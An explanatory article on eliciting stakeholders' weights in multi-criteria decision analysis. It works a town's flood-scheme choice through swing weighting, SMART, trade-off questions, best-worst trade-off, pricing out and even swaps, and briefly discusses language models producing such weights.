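# Eliciting stakeholders' weights over conflicting objectives: the classical methods and their use as a benchmark for language models

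## What does a weight on an objective mean?

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing between options when people have several objectives and no option is best on all of them. Analysts have used it to rank military bases, lay out metro lines and schedule hospital appointments. Most versions use a weighted sum, in which the analyst scores every option on every objective, multiplies each score by that objective's weight and adds up the results. The weights are hard to set because they express a judgement about how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. Analysts can't look that judgement up, so they have to get it from the stakeholders, the people who can affect a decision or are affected by it, either by questioning them or by studying their choices. Recently, researchers have also begun to ask language models for it.

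### The additive model

An objective is something a stakeholder wants to increase or reduce, such as cost. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) advises British civil servants to phrase objectives as "maximise" or "minimise" and set no targets, because the purpose is to trade achievement on one objective against achievement on another. An attribute is the measurable scale on which an objective is judged, such as cost in millions of euros. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) makes the same distinction between a criterion, which expresses what the decision maker hopes for, and an attribute, which anyone can read off a description of the option.

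Each attribute has a range, the span from the worst to the best level that the decision takes into account. A value function turns levels into scores, from 0 at the worst end to 1 at the best. It need not be a straight line. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points out of 100, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. For this reason Morton distinguishes a value function from a rescaling of the data. Rescaling needs only the data, but a value function also needs the stakeholder's judgement of whether the first twenty extra calls matter more than the last twenty.

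The additive model combines the scores. For an option x with levels x₁, x₂, …, xₙ on n attributes, its overall value is

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ),

where vᵢ is the value function for attribute i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give this as the standard form. It is valid only if the trade-offs a person makes between some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others.

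A weight is the share of overall value gained by moving one attribute from its worst level to its best, a move decision analysts call a swing. In the formula, an option at its worst level on every attribute has V = 0. Moving attribute i alone to its best level raises its score vᵢ from 0 to 1 and changes no other term, so V rises by wᵢ. The weights sum to 1 because all the swings together take an option from the worst possible profile, where V = 0, to the best, where V = 1.

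### A town chooses a flood scheme

Suppose a town is comparing three flood schemes on homes protected, cost and wetland lost. From worst to best, the ranges are 200 to 1,000 homes, 30 million to 10 million euros, and 40 to 0 hectares of lost wetland. All three value functions are straight lines, so protecting 600 homes and spending 20 million euros each score 0.5. One stakeholder has weights of 0.50 for homes, 0.30 for cost and 0.20 for wetland.

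| Scheme | Homes protected (score) | Cost, € million (score) | Wetland lost, hectares (score) | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 (0.250) | 12 (0.900) | 5 (0.875) | 0.570 |
| C | 650 (0.5625) | 20 (0.500) | 15 (0.625) | 0.556 |
| B | 900 (0.875) | 26 (0.200) | 30 (0.250) | 0.548 |
| Weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |

For scheme A the sum is 0.50 × 0.250 + 0.30 × 0.900 + 0.20 × 0.875 = 0.570. A wins narrowly because it is cheap and spares the wetland, although it protects the fewest homes.

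No scheme beats another on all three attributes, so the town needs weights to choose between them. A fourth scheme that protected 400 homes and lost 5 hectares of wetland, but cost 14 million euros, would rank below A whenever cost had a positive weight. The ranking of A, B and C depends on the weights and can change when they shift slightly. Raising the weight on homes from 0.50 to 0.52, and shrinking the other two in proportion, moves B from last place to first.

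The weights also imply trade-offs between objectives. A weight of 0.50 over 800 homes is 0.000625 per home, 0.30 over 20 million euros is 0.015 per million, and 0.20 over 40 hectares is 0.005 per hectare. This stakeholder would therefore give up protection for 24 homes to save a million euros, or about 41,700 euros a home, and for 8 homes to save a hectare of wetland. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls such a rate a value trade-off, meaning how much one objective must gain to compensate for a loss on another. Morton similarly describes weights as exchange rates between scales that start out in different currencies. These rates help the stakeholder check the weights, because many people have a view on whether 41,700 euros is too much to spend on protecting a home, while few have one on whether 0.30 is the right weight for cost.

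Compared with A, C protects 250 more homes, which adds 0.156 to its total. It also costs 8 million more, which subtracts 0.120, and destroys 10 more hectares, which subtracts 0.050. A's total is therefore higher by 0.014.

The zero point for the overall values in the last column of the table is arbitrary. A scheme at the worst end of all three ranges scores 0, but might still be better than no flood defence. Differences between overall values are meaningful but ratios are not, and the Government Analysis Function warns against reading one option as having "twice the benefit" of another. The same guidance leaves cost out of the weighted sum and compares overall benefit with cost in a separate step, so that the results fit with cost-benefit analysis. Morton's worked example, a person buying a house, includes the price as one of four attributes. The flood example also includes cost, because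 the town most needs to settle how much money a protected home is worth.

### Why a weight belongs to a range

In ordinary speech, people say that safety matters more than money, or wetlands more than budgets, without mentioning amounts. The additive model cannot represent such statements. Morton calls the question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" ill-formed, but the question of how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives can be answered. Eisenführ, Weber and Langer (2010), in *Decision making under certainty and with multiple objectives*, write that attributes have no importance "per se" and that a weight makes sense only relative to the range of its attribute.

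The standard illustration, which appears in the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, is a family buying a car. If all the cars on the shortlist have about the same safety rating, safety should get a low weight, because the swing from the worst to the best of them is negligible. The family still cares about safety and would put it near the top if asked in the abstract, but their choice among these cars barely affects it.

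In the flood scheme, the stakeholder's weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 come from raw scores of 100 for the homes swing, 60 for the cost swing and 40 for the wetland swing, each divided by their total of 200. If the council caps the budget at 20 million euros, the cost range shrinks to 10 to 20 million. The cost swing then saves 10 million instead of 20 million, so with a straight-line value function it is worth half as much. The raw scores must become 100, 30 and 40, and dividing each by their total of 170 gives weights of 0.588, 0.176 and 0.235.

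The weight on cost has fallen from second place to third, below wetland, and the weights on homes and wetland have both risen, but the stakeholder's preferences have not changed. A million euros is still worth 24 homes to them, and a hectare of wetland is still worth 8. Scheme B is now over budget, and of the two schemes left, A still beats C, by 0.494 to 0.478.

Keeping the old weights would have been an easy mistake to make, since 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 look like a complete description of what the stakeholder cares about. On the shorter range, a cost weight of 0.30 covers only 10 million euros, so each million would count as much as 48 homes, twice as many as before. This accidental doubling can change the decision. Suppose the engineers cut the cost of C to 18 million euros. C then beats A by 0.586 to 0.570 on the original range, and by 0.513 to 0.494 on the shorter range with corrected weights.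 With the old weights on the shorter range, A wins by 0.540 to 0.466.

The correction halves the weight only because the value function is linear. In general, the raw weight falls by the share of the old swing's value that the new range excludes. Morton's house buyer gets half the value of the whole price range when the price drops from 220,000 to 180,000 pounds, and the other half when it drops from 180,000 to 120,000. Capping the price at 180,000 pounds would therefore remove 40 per cent of the price range but half of the raw weight.

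Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, collect three decades of textbook warnings against weighting objectives by importance without considering their ranges. In one, from 1994, the psychologist Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron criticized SMART, an early and popular weighting technique that Edwards himself had devised. They wrote that its failure to account for range was an error that made it "not intellectually acceptable". The practice continues despite these warnings. Parnell and Trainor found that their students said they understood the point but then went back to rating importance, and experiments show that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes.

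Before asking whether two people, two methods or a person and a machine agree about weights, one has to check that both sets of weights refer to the same swings. The analyst could just as well have set the town's ranges by the three schemes themselves, from 400 to 900 homes, 26 to 12 million euros and 30 to 5 hectares. The same stakeholder's weights would then be 0.483, 0.324 and 0.193 instead of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the schemes would come out in the same order. Both sets express the same preferences, but a reader who saw only the weights could take them for a mild disagreement between two people.

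### Value and utility

The numbers in the additive model measure how strongly a person prefers one sure outcome to another. In Smith and Dyer's example, a doctor comparing job locations gives San Francisco 100 points, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. The points rank the cities and also show that moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement (40 points) than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points). Squaring every score would keep the ranking but change the relative sizes of the gaps. That would affect a weighted sum, which balances gaps on one attribute against gaps on another.

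Nothing so far accounts for the council's attitude to risk. Suppose a novel barrier has an even chance of protecting 1,000 homes or 200, while a conventional one will protect 600 for certain. On the town's straight-line value function, 600 homes score 0.5, which is also the average score of the gamble. A cautious council might still much prefer the certain 600, and its value function would not show this. To measure that preference, an analyst has to ask about gambles directly. If the council finds 500 homes for certain as good as the risky barrier, then 500 homes get a utility of 0.5, although their value is 0.375.

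For this reason, decision analysts distinguish "value" from "utility". Bhattacharjya and Kephart, in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps*, follow Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who reserved "utility function" for preferences under uncertainty. Utilities are necessary when the outcomes of the options are seriously uncertain, but they are harder to obtain because eliciting them involves questions about gambles, which Morton observes many people find confusing or irrelevant. Computer scientists use the terms more loosely. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a "utility function" for choosing flights and headphones. A decision analyst would call it a value function, because it is a weighted sum over known attributes and involves no gambles.

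### Where the theory came from, and why weights are back

The theory grew out of the study of risky choice. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* traces it from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947 through Leonard Savage in 1954 to Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* in 1976, which extended the axioms of rational choice to value trade-offs. Raiffa and Edwards had made the first attempts at the multi-objective problem in the 1960s. In October 1975 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria held a workshop on the subject, whose proceedings Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977) edited as *Conflicting objectives in decisions*. Keeney's *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, an early memorandum for the same institute, dealt with public disputes much like the town's and proposed modelling the preferences of each interested group separately.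 Detlof von Winterfeldt and Edwards combined the mathematics with the psychology of judgement in a 1986 textbook, *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research*. As Smith and Dyer note, Keeney and Raiffa never mention strength of preference and build their value functions from trade-offs between attributes, whereas von Winterfeldt and Edwards discuss it carefully. Most practitioners now rely on strength of preference, often without saying so.

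Language models have revived interest in weights for several reasons, including speed. Jovine and colleagues argue that people have no quick way to state their preferences accurately, and that a model can work from a plain verbal description instead. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, make a similar case for hospitals. They argue that questioning patients, doctors and managers is slow and hard to repeat, while a model playing each role can produce weights on demand. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, are instead motivated by the opacity of a model's reasoning. Having the model produce explicit weights gives people something to inspect.

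Weights are also used in training language models. *Meta-Aligner* (2026), a method for training a language model on several objectives at once, uses separate reward models to score each answer for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then combines the scores in a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does without reward models but also aims for trade-offs that respect user-specified weights. *Meta-Aligner* describes its weights as the "relative importance" of each objective, but as in the car example, a weight's effect depends on how much the scores vary. If answers differ by ten points on helpfulness and by a tenth of a point on harmlessness, equal weights leave harmlessness with almost no influence on the total.

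Whether a model's proposed weights suit a particular person is a separate matter. If stakeholders have answered a structured set of questions about their own trade-offs, the weights derived from their answers can serve as a reference for checking the model's, provided the questioning was sound. Boresta and colleagues checked their models' weights only for internal consistency because they held that no external reference exists, which is true for a hospital that has never questioned its patients.

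## How does swing weighting work?

Swing weighting obtains weights by asking a person to rate improvements of a stated size. The analyst first sets the range of each objective, because every question refers to these ranges.

In the flood example, the stakeholder first imagines a scheme that is as bad as possible on every attribute. It protects only 200 homes, costs 30 million euros and destroys 40 hectares of wetland. The analyst then asks which attribute the stakeholder would move to its best level first, leaving the other two unchanged. Morton puts this question to his house buyer as a story about a fairy godmother who grants wishes but doesn't know how many she has left, so the buyer has to rank the wishes.

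The stakeholder chooses homes first, then cost, then wetland. The analyst gives 100 points to the first swing, protecting 800 more homes, and asks the stakeholder to rate the other two in proportion to it. The stakeholder gives 60 points to saving 20 million euros and 40 to sparing 40 hectares of wetland. Dividing each rating by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for homes, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for wetland.

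| Attribute | Swing | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes protected | 200 to 1,000 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Cost, € million | 30 to 10 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Wetland lost, hectares | 40 to 0 | 40 | 0.20 |

Each swing adds its own weight to the worst scheme's value, so rating cost at 60 and homes at 100 makes the cost weight 0.6 times the homes weight. With n attributes, the ratings give n − 1 such ratios, which determine all the weights once they are required to sum to 1. The top rating of 100 is arbitrary, and Morton uses 1.00 instead. In his example, a buyer's ratings of 1.00 for price, 0.85 for closeness to the centre, 0.50 for size and 0.30 for character become weights of 0.38, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11.

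### Checking the ratings

Three ratings for three attributes cannot contradict one another, so a careful analyst checks for consistency by asking more questions than are needed to calculate the weights. For example, ratings of 40 for sparing the wetland and 60 for saving the 20 million euros imply that the first is worth two-thirds as much as the second. The analyst can ask the stakeholder about this comparison directly, and the stakeholder may disagree with it.

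Another check compares a combination of swings with a single swing. The ratings for cost and wetland total 100, the same as the rating for homes, so the stakeholder should be indifferent between making both of those swings and making the homes swing alone. If they would much rather protect the homes, the ratings for cost and wetland are too high. Parnell and Trainor describe a "balance beam" method that relies mainly on comparisons like this. The analyst collects preferences between groups of swings, writes them as inequalities, and asks for only a few ratios to determine the weights.

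The final weights can still surprise the person who supplied them. Morton imagines a decision maker asking why safety has such a low weight, and suggests calling each number the weight of a swing to avoid this misunderstanding.

### Direct rating, point allocation and SMART

The simplest alternative is direct rating, in which people give each objective a number for its importance. *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare*, a review aimed at poorer countries, reports that this method requires one question per criterion and rates its chance of bias as high. In point allocation, people divide 100 points among the objectives, so giving more points to one leaves fewer for the others.

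Either format can produce valid weights if people apply the numbers to swings. Parnell and Trainor use point allocation with groups. Each member spreads 100 points over the attributes, considering each attribute's range as well as its importance. Members with unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again until it agrees on an order. Everyone then allocates points again, keeping to that order, and the analyst averages the results.

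Edwards (1976) set out the procedure for SMART, the simple multi-attribute rating technique, in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*. People rank the dimensions by importance and give the least important one 10 points. They then decide how many times more important the next one is, and continue up the list, revising earlier numbers when the implied ratios look wrong. Edwards started at 10 so that people could make fine distinctions in whole numbers. He advised using about eight dimensions and thought fifteen too many, because the minor ones would get almost no weight.

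For the flood scheme, a stakeholder who had the swings in mind would give wetland 10, cost 15 and homes 25, which produces the same weights as before. However, the healthcare review warns that when people compare each item only with the one below it, a single bad ratio can distort the whole set of weights. Suppose the stakeholder says that cost is worth twice as much as wetland, when their considered view is one and a half times. Cost then gets 20 and homes, at five-thirds of cost, gets 33.3, so the weights become 0.53 for homes, 0.32 for cost and 0.16 for wetland. Scheme B, the most expensive of the three, now beats A by 0.563 to 0.554, because overrating cost also raised the rating for homes. In swing weighting, an error of the same proportion would raise the cost rating from 60 to 80 but leave the ratio of homes to wetland unchanged, and A would still win. People can guard against this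 problem if they follow Edwards's instruction to check all the implied ratios.

A more serious problem with SMART is that respondents judge how much more important one dimension is than another without being given a range for either. Edwards wrote that equal differences in weighted scores should correspond to equal changes in desirability, and that respondents usually needed careful instruction to grasp this. But someone who has rated the importance of money without a range has no reason to lower the number when the council caps the flood budget, although the cost swing is then worth only half as much.

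*SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) replaced the question about importance with one about swings, which the extra S in SMARTS stands for. In SMARTER, stakeholders only rank the swings, and a formula calculates the weights from that ranking.

Experiments confirm that importance ratings barely respond to the range of outcomes. Fischer (1995) tested three methods in two experiments and found that direct importance weights did not change when the range did. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires under both methods they tested. The shortfall was larger when people stated ratios directly than when the researchers derived the weights by regression.

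A possible defence of importance ratings is that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded this from two experiments, and also that people see no reason to change their weights when an analyst makes a minor change to the options. If so, the ratings are valid for the imagined range, but the analyst doesn't know that range and so cannot match the weight to a value function. Von Nitzsch and Weber also looked at weights based on people's intuitive ranges and did not find them better than weights elicited over other ranges.

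### The swing weight matrix

Parnell and Trainor devised the swing weight matrix to keep people from basing weights on importance alone, and to give large organisations a record of the reasons for each weight. The matrix is a three-by-three grid. Its columns run from high to low importance for the decision, and its rows from high to low variation in the attribute. The group places every attribute in a cell before anyone assigns a number. An attribute must then get a higher weight than any attribute below it, to its right, or both. The grid doesn't rank a very important attribute that hardly varies against a minor one that varies a great deal, so the group has to judge such pairs.

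The group next rates the attributes, typically starting with 100 for the top left-hand cell, and normalises the ratings as usual. The weights still depend on ratio judgements, but the matrix helps the group spot some inconsistent ones and see when a range has changed. If the flood budget is capped, for example, cost moves down a row but stays in the same column, so the group can see that cost's weight should fall.

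The importance axis is the weak point. Parnell and Trainor themselves write that importance weights have no mathematical definition, so the group has to define the levels of importance for each decision. For the US Army's 2005 review of about 100 bases, three experienced analysts with doctorates needed several hours to define them.

### Weights in a hierarchy

When there are many attributes, analysts often arrange them as a tree, with broad objectives at the top and attributes at the ends of the branches. People weight the attributes within each branch against one another, giving local weights that sum to 1, and then weight the branches. An attribute's overall weight is its local weight multiplied by the weight of every branch above it.

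Suppose the town divides cost into construction, which ranges from 24 million to 8 million euros, and long-term upkeep, which ranges from 6 million to 2 million. The stakeholder values a million euros saved equally in either budget. The construction swing saves 16 million and the upkeep swing saves 4 million, so the local weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying by the branch weight of 0.30 gives 0.24 for construction and 0.06 for upkeep.

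The ranges matter at both levels. If someone gives the two kinds of cost equal local weights because both are money, each gets a final weight of 0.15, and a million euros of upkeep counts four times as much as a million euros of construction. The branch weight represents the value of making every swing in the branch at once, which here means saving the full 20 million. A person who rates "cost" or "the environment" as a heading, without picturing those changes together, is rating importance instead of the swings. Splitting an objective into more parts can also inflate its total weight.

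### Eleven stakeholders and a campus energy system

*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) used swing weighting to compare ways of supplying Ruhr University Bochum, in Germany, with carbon-free energy in 2045. The campus has 37,600 students and uses about as much energy as 12,000 households. The researchers first asked 16 people, including managers, students, staff, energy experts and a climate campaigner, what they wanted from the energy system. The researchers then grouped the answers into five broad objectives, measured by 11 attributes such as annual running costs and the number of lorry deliveries.

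An energy model then generated 691 possible systems, and the researchers calculated the range of each attribute across all of them, allowing for uncertainty. They asked for weights after this step so that the swings covered outcomes the campus could get. Twelve people took part in the second round of interviews, but two who shared responsibility for decisions answered jointly, so the study counted 11 stakeholders. In the same interviews, the researchers elicited value functions for the most important attributes under each broad objective and assumed linear functions for the rest.

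Most stakeholders gave economic performance the most weight and quality of life on campus the least. They differed most over economic performance, environmental sustainability and security of supply. The cheapest system ranked between 50th and 200th for every stakeholder, although these rankings used a non-additive formula because most stakeholders had rejected the implications of the additive one.

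Two answers show how much interpretation remains after the interviews. One stakeholder gave energy diversity a weight of zero, arguing that a wider mix of technologies would need more staff. But staffing was already one of the 11 attributes, and a swing question holds the other attributes fixed. The extra staff should therefore count under staffing, and the weight on diversity should reflect only whether diversity is worth having for its own sake. Another stakeholder, with long professional experience in the field, declined to weight the environmental objectives because the chosen attributes did not support a general statement of preference. Bergup and colleagues later describe this person as giving the environment a relatively low weight, although the person had declined to weight it.

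### Can people judge ratios of value differences?

Swing weighting assumes that people can say how many times better one improvement is than another, not only which they prefer. Some theorists doubt that such comparisons are meaningful. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Mark Machina, who wrote in 1981 that if anyone asked him to compare strengths of preference, he would respond "by asking what it meant". An observer can see which of two drinks a person takes, but no choice directly reveals that they like one three times as much as the other.

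Smith and Dyer present their paper as an argument between themselves, in which Smith tries to replace strength of preference with willingness to pay. If the doctor choosing between cities finds a salary of 100,000 dollars in Los Angeles as good as 120,000 in Ann Arbor, moving from Ann Arbor to Los Angeles is worth 20,000 dollars. Dyer replies that these sums can be added up only if they don't depend on the doctor's salary or on the other attributes. Strength of preference needs the same assumption, called difference independence, which is that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Swing weighting is very vulnerable to failures of this assumption because it starts with every attribute at its worst level. If a life extension lasts zero years, for example, a sensible person would give no points to improving its quality, however much they care about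 health.

Dyer reports that in practice people readily compare improvements, even when no money is involved. Their willingness is weak evidence that their answers are accurate, since people also answer questions about importance. The healthcare review rates doubt about whether decision makers can quantify their preferences as a strong limitation. It also rates the chance of bias as moderate to high when SMART is combined with swings. Both ratings are its authors' own judgement.

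Changing the ranges is a better test, because a person who is really judging the size of an improvement should give fewer points to a smaller one. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* reports an experiment with four methods, in which swing weights and trade-off weights changed significantly more with the ranges than direct ratios or the pairwise importance comparisons of the analytic hierarchy process did. So people do take account of the swing when the question describes it. They could still adjust too little, because the experiment only shows that they adjust more than they do with methods whose weights hardly change at all.

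Ratings can also be useful without being exact. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated random error in people's judgements and found that ratios gave better decisions than rankings alone, as long as the error was not too large. The simulated errors were unbiased, but a tendency to adjust too little for ranges pushes everyone's weights in a predictable direction.

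An analyst can test an individual's ratings by turning them into choices. With a straight-line value function, rating cost at 60 against 100 for homes implies that the stakeholder finds saving 20 million euros exactly as good as protecting 480 more homes. If they clearly prefer one to the other, the rating is wrong. Edwards designed SMART to avoid such questions because, in his experience, people answered them unreliably and busy officials found them boring. The officials either rejected the process or accepted whatever answers the sequence of questions suggested. His objection also applies in part to swing weighting, which asks people to start from a scheme that nobody has proposed.

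## How do trade-off questions work?

In a trade-off question, the stakeholder says how much of one objective would make up for a stated loss on another, instead of giving a rating. The analyst calculates the weights from the answers. The standard procedure, which Keeney and Raiffa described in their 1976 book, uses the same ranges and additive model as swing weighting.

### From indifference points to weights

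The stakeholder first ranks the swings, as in swing weighting. Homes again comes top, followed by cost and then wetland, so it has the largest weight.

The analyst then presents pairs of schemes that differ on two attributes. In the first pair, both schemes destroy 40 hectares of wetland. One protects 200 homes and costs 10 million euros. The other costs 30 million, and the stakeholder says how many homes it would have to protect to be just as good. The analyst knows from the ranking that 1,000 homes would be more than enough and 200 too few, and so tries levels in between until the stakeholder has no preference between the two schemes. Suppose this happens at 680 homes. In the second pair, the stakeholder finds that sparing all the wetland is as good as raising the number of protected homes from 200 to 520.

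Attributes at their worst levels add nothing to an option's value, so each answer gives a short equation. Let B be the most important attribute, k the other attribute in the pair, and x the level of B at the indifference point. As Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, show, setting the values of the two options equal gives

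w_k = w_B v_B(x).

With n attributes there are n − 1 of these equations, and the last equation is that the weights sum to 1. On a linear value function, 680 homes score 0.6 and 520 score 0.4, so the weight on cost is 0.6 times the weight on homes, and the weight on wetland is 0.4 times the weight on homes. The three weights therefore sum to twice the weight on homes, which gives 0.50 for homes, 0.30 for cost and 0.20 for wetland, the same weights as swing weighting.

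The stakeholder adjusts the most important attribute because its swing is large enough to match any other. If the analyst instead asked what saving would be as good as protecting 1,000 homes rather than 200, the question would have no answer within the range, because even the full 20 million euros would be worth less to the stakeholder.

Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2022), in *Best-worst Tradeoff method*, asked questions like these of a manager at the Dutch company Vopak who knew how shippers choose between ports. She first answered that raising a port's reputation from 3.8 to 6.06 on a seven-point scale was worth as much as cutting handling charges from 223 to 180 euros per container. Her value function for charges gives 180 euros a score of a little over a third, so the weight on reputation is a little over a third of the weight on charges.

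### How the value function affects the weights

The analyst needs to know the value function for homes before turning 680 homes into a weight. For example, the first homes protected might matter more to the stakeholder than later ones, with value following the square root of the distance along the range. The same two answers would then give different weights.

| Attribute | Full swing is worth raising homes from 200 to | Score on a straight line | Weight | Score on a square root | Weight |
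|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes protected | 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Cost | 680 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.775 | 0.322 |
| Wetland lost | 520 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.632 | 0.263 |

In the trade-off procedure, an error in the value function for homes changes every weight. Swing ratings avoid this problem because they compare whole swings, so the shape of the value function doesn't affect the weights.

The analyst can use trade-offs to measure the value function too. The level that scores 0.5 is called the midvalue. By the usual definition, which Sun and colleagues give, a person would give up the same amount of another attribute to get from the worst level to the midvalue as from the midvalue to the best level. The square-root stakeholder's midvalue is 400 homes, because they would pay about 12.9 million euros to go from 200 homes to 400 and the same to go from 400 to 1,000. For someone with a straight-line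 value function, the midvalue would be 600 homes.

### Why theorists prefer these questions

To answer a trade-off question, a person only has to say which of two options they prefer and at what point they become indifferent between them. In principle, an observer could find that point by watching what the person chooses. Swing weighting, by contrast, requires people to say how many times better one improvement is than another, and theorists such as Machina doubt that this means anything. Liang and colleagues credit the trade-off procedure with a strong axiomatic foundation. If a person's preferences satisfy the conditions for an additive model, and the analyst has the right value functions, the analyst can calculate the weights from the indifference points using algebra.

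The questions also state amounts, which makes it harder for stakeholders to answer about importance in the abstract. The answers can remain useful when an objective's range changes. This stakeholder finds saving 20 million euros as good as protecting 480 more homes. If the council caps the budget at 20 million, the analyst can assume straight-line value functions, infer that saving 10 million is as good as protecting 240 more homes, and recalculate the weights without asking more questions.

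The questions also don't have to start from the worst scheme. Liang and colleagues point out that the attributes outside the comparison can take any level, as long as each has the same level in both options. The analyst could start from scheme C, which protects 650 homes for 20 million euros, and ask how many homes it would have to protect if it cost 25 million. If the answer is 770, a million euros is again worth 24 homes.

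### Why respondents find them hard

Choosing between two schemes is easier than naming the exact level at which they become equally good. The standard version also uses two bad schemes that nobody has proposed. Edwards found that such questions bored officials, who answered them unreliably. More realistic options might help, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that extreme values can make answers more consistent.

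The starting point can also bias the answers. A stakeholder who begins at 200 homes and works upwards may stop too soon. Sun and colleagues found this form of anchoring in an experiment with 336 people. If this stakeholder stopped 80 homes short on both questions, at 600 and 440, the weights would be 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167. Scheme B would then beat A by 0.583 to 0.535.

With only n − 1 answers, the analyst cannot detect such an error, because some set of weights will always fit. Keeney and Raiffa therefore recommended asking extra questions. Liang and colleagues complain that Keeney and Raiffa did not specify how many to ask or which attributes to compare.

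### Best-worst trade-off

Liang and colleagues devised the best-worst trade-off method to determine which extra questions to ask. The stakeholder compares the most important attribute with each of the others, as before, and then compares each of the others with the least important. The comparison between the most and least important attributes belongs to both sets, so n attributes require 2n − 3 questions.

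In the flood example, we also need to ask the stakeholder how far the cost would have to fall from 30 million euros to be as good as sparing all the wetland. The earlier answers imply a fall of 13.3 million, but suppose the stakeholder says 10 million. The cost swing is then worth twice the wetland swing. Since the homes swing is worth 1.67 times the cost swing, it should be worth 3.33 times the wetland swing, but the stakeholder's earlier answer gave a ratio of 2.5.

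No set of weights fits all three answers exactly, so the method chooses the weights that minimize the largest gap between a stated ratio and a fitted one. These weights are 0.488 for homes, 0.330 for cost and 0.182 for wetland. The fitted ratios are 1.48 for homes to cost, 1.81 for cost to wetland and 2.69 for homes to wetland, each 0.19 away from the stakeholder's answer.

When answers conflict too much, the analyst asks the person to revise them. Liang and colleagues measure the conflict on a scale from 0 to 1 and set cut-offs between 0.31 and 0.41 for problems with four to nine attributes. They obtained the cut-offs by simulating random answers, some that ranked the attributes the same way in both sets of comparisons and some that did not. Answers that pass the test agree reasonably well with one another but could still be wrong.

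Sun and colleagues give another reason for using both sets of comparisons. People who adjust too little give the middle attributes too low a weight when comparing them with the most important attribute, and too high a weight when comparing them with the least important one. Combining the two sets should cancel some of this bias.

### Pricing out

In pricing out, the stakeholder makes every trade-off in money. The analyst picks reference levels for the other attributes and asks what change in cost would compensate for moving each option to those levels. The options then differ only in cost.

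Under the straight-line weights, protecting a home is worth about 41,700 euros and a hectare of wetland is worth about 333,000 euros. These values can be used to adjust each scheme's cost to match scheme A, which protects 400 homes and destroys 5 hectares. Scheme C protects 250 more homes than A, worth 10.4 million euros, and destroys 10 more hectares, worth 3.3 million. Its cost of 20 million is therefore equivalent to 12.9 million for a scheme with A's homes and wetland. The same calculation gives 13.5 million for scheme B. A costs 12 million, so it is better than C by 0.9 million and better than B by 1.5 million.

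A council can judge a lead of 0.9 million euros more easily than a lead of 0.014 in overall value. But a single price per home works only if the value functions are straight lines. The stakeholder with the square-root value function would pay far more for the first hundred homes than for the last hundred, so the analyst would have to ask for a separate price for each change.

### Even swaps

In *Even swaps* (1998), John Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa proposed a method that needs no weights. The stakeholder changes an option on one attribute and makes a compensating change on another, so that the new version is as good as the old one. These swaps are chosen to make two options equal on an attribute, which the stakeholder can then ignore when comparing them. The stakeholder repeats this until one option is at least as good as the others on every remaining attribute.

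To compare C with A, the stakeholder first reduces C's wetland loss from 15 hectares to A's 5 and gives up protection for 80 homes in return, which leaves C protecting 570. The stakeholder then gives up another 192 homes to cut C's cost from 20 million euros to A's 12 million, which leaves 378. A protects 400 homes at the same cost and wetland loss, so it is better than C. Two similar swaps reduce B to 364 homes, so A is also better than B.

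Often a few swaps are enough to reach a decision. In an example from Bhattacharjya and Kephart, a manager is choosing between four job candidates on experience, technical skills, communication skills and references. She drops one who is no better than a rival on anything, and another whose single advantage is too small to matter. The remaining two, Alice and Chris, have equal communication skills, so she ignores that attribute. She then decides that a one-point improvement in Alice's technical skills would be worth a year of Alice's experience. After that swap, Alice matches or beats Chris on everything.

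Some swaps are impossible. For example, a scheme that protects only 250 homes cannot give up 80 of them without falling below the bottom of the range. The stakeholder can then start from the other attribute, lowering the number of homes to match the rival scheme and reducing the loss of wetland to compensate. Bhattacharjya and Kephart prove that at least one of the two swaps is always possible if neither option is better on both attributes, but they also cite research in which people gave inconsistent answers when the swap was reversed.

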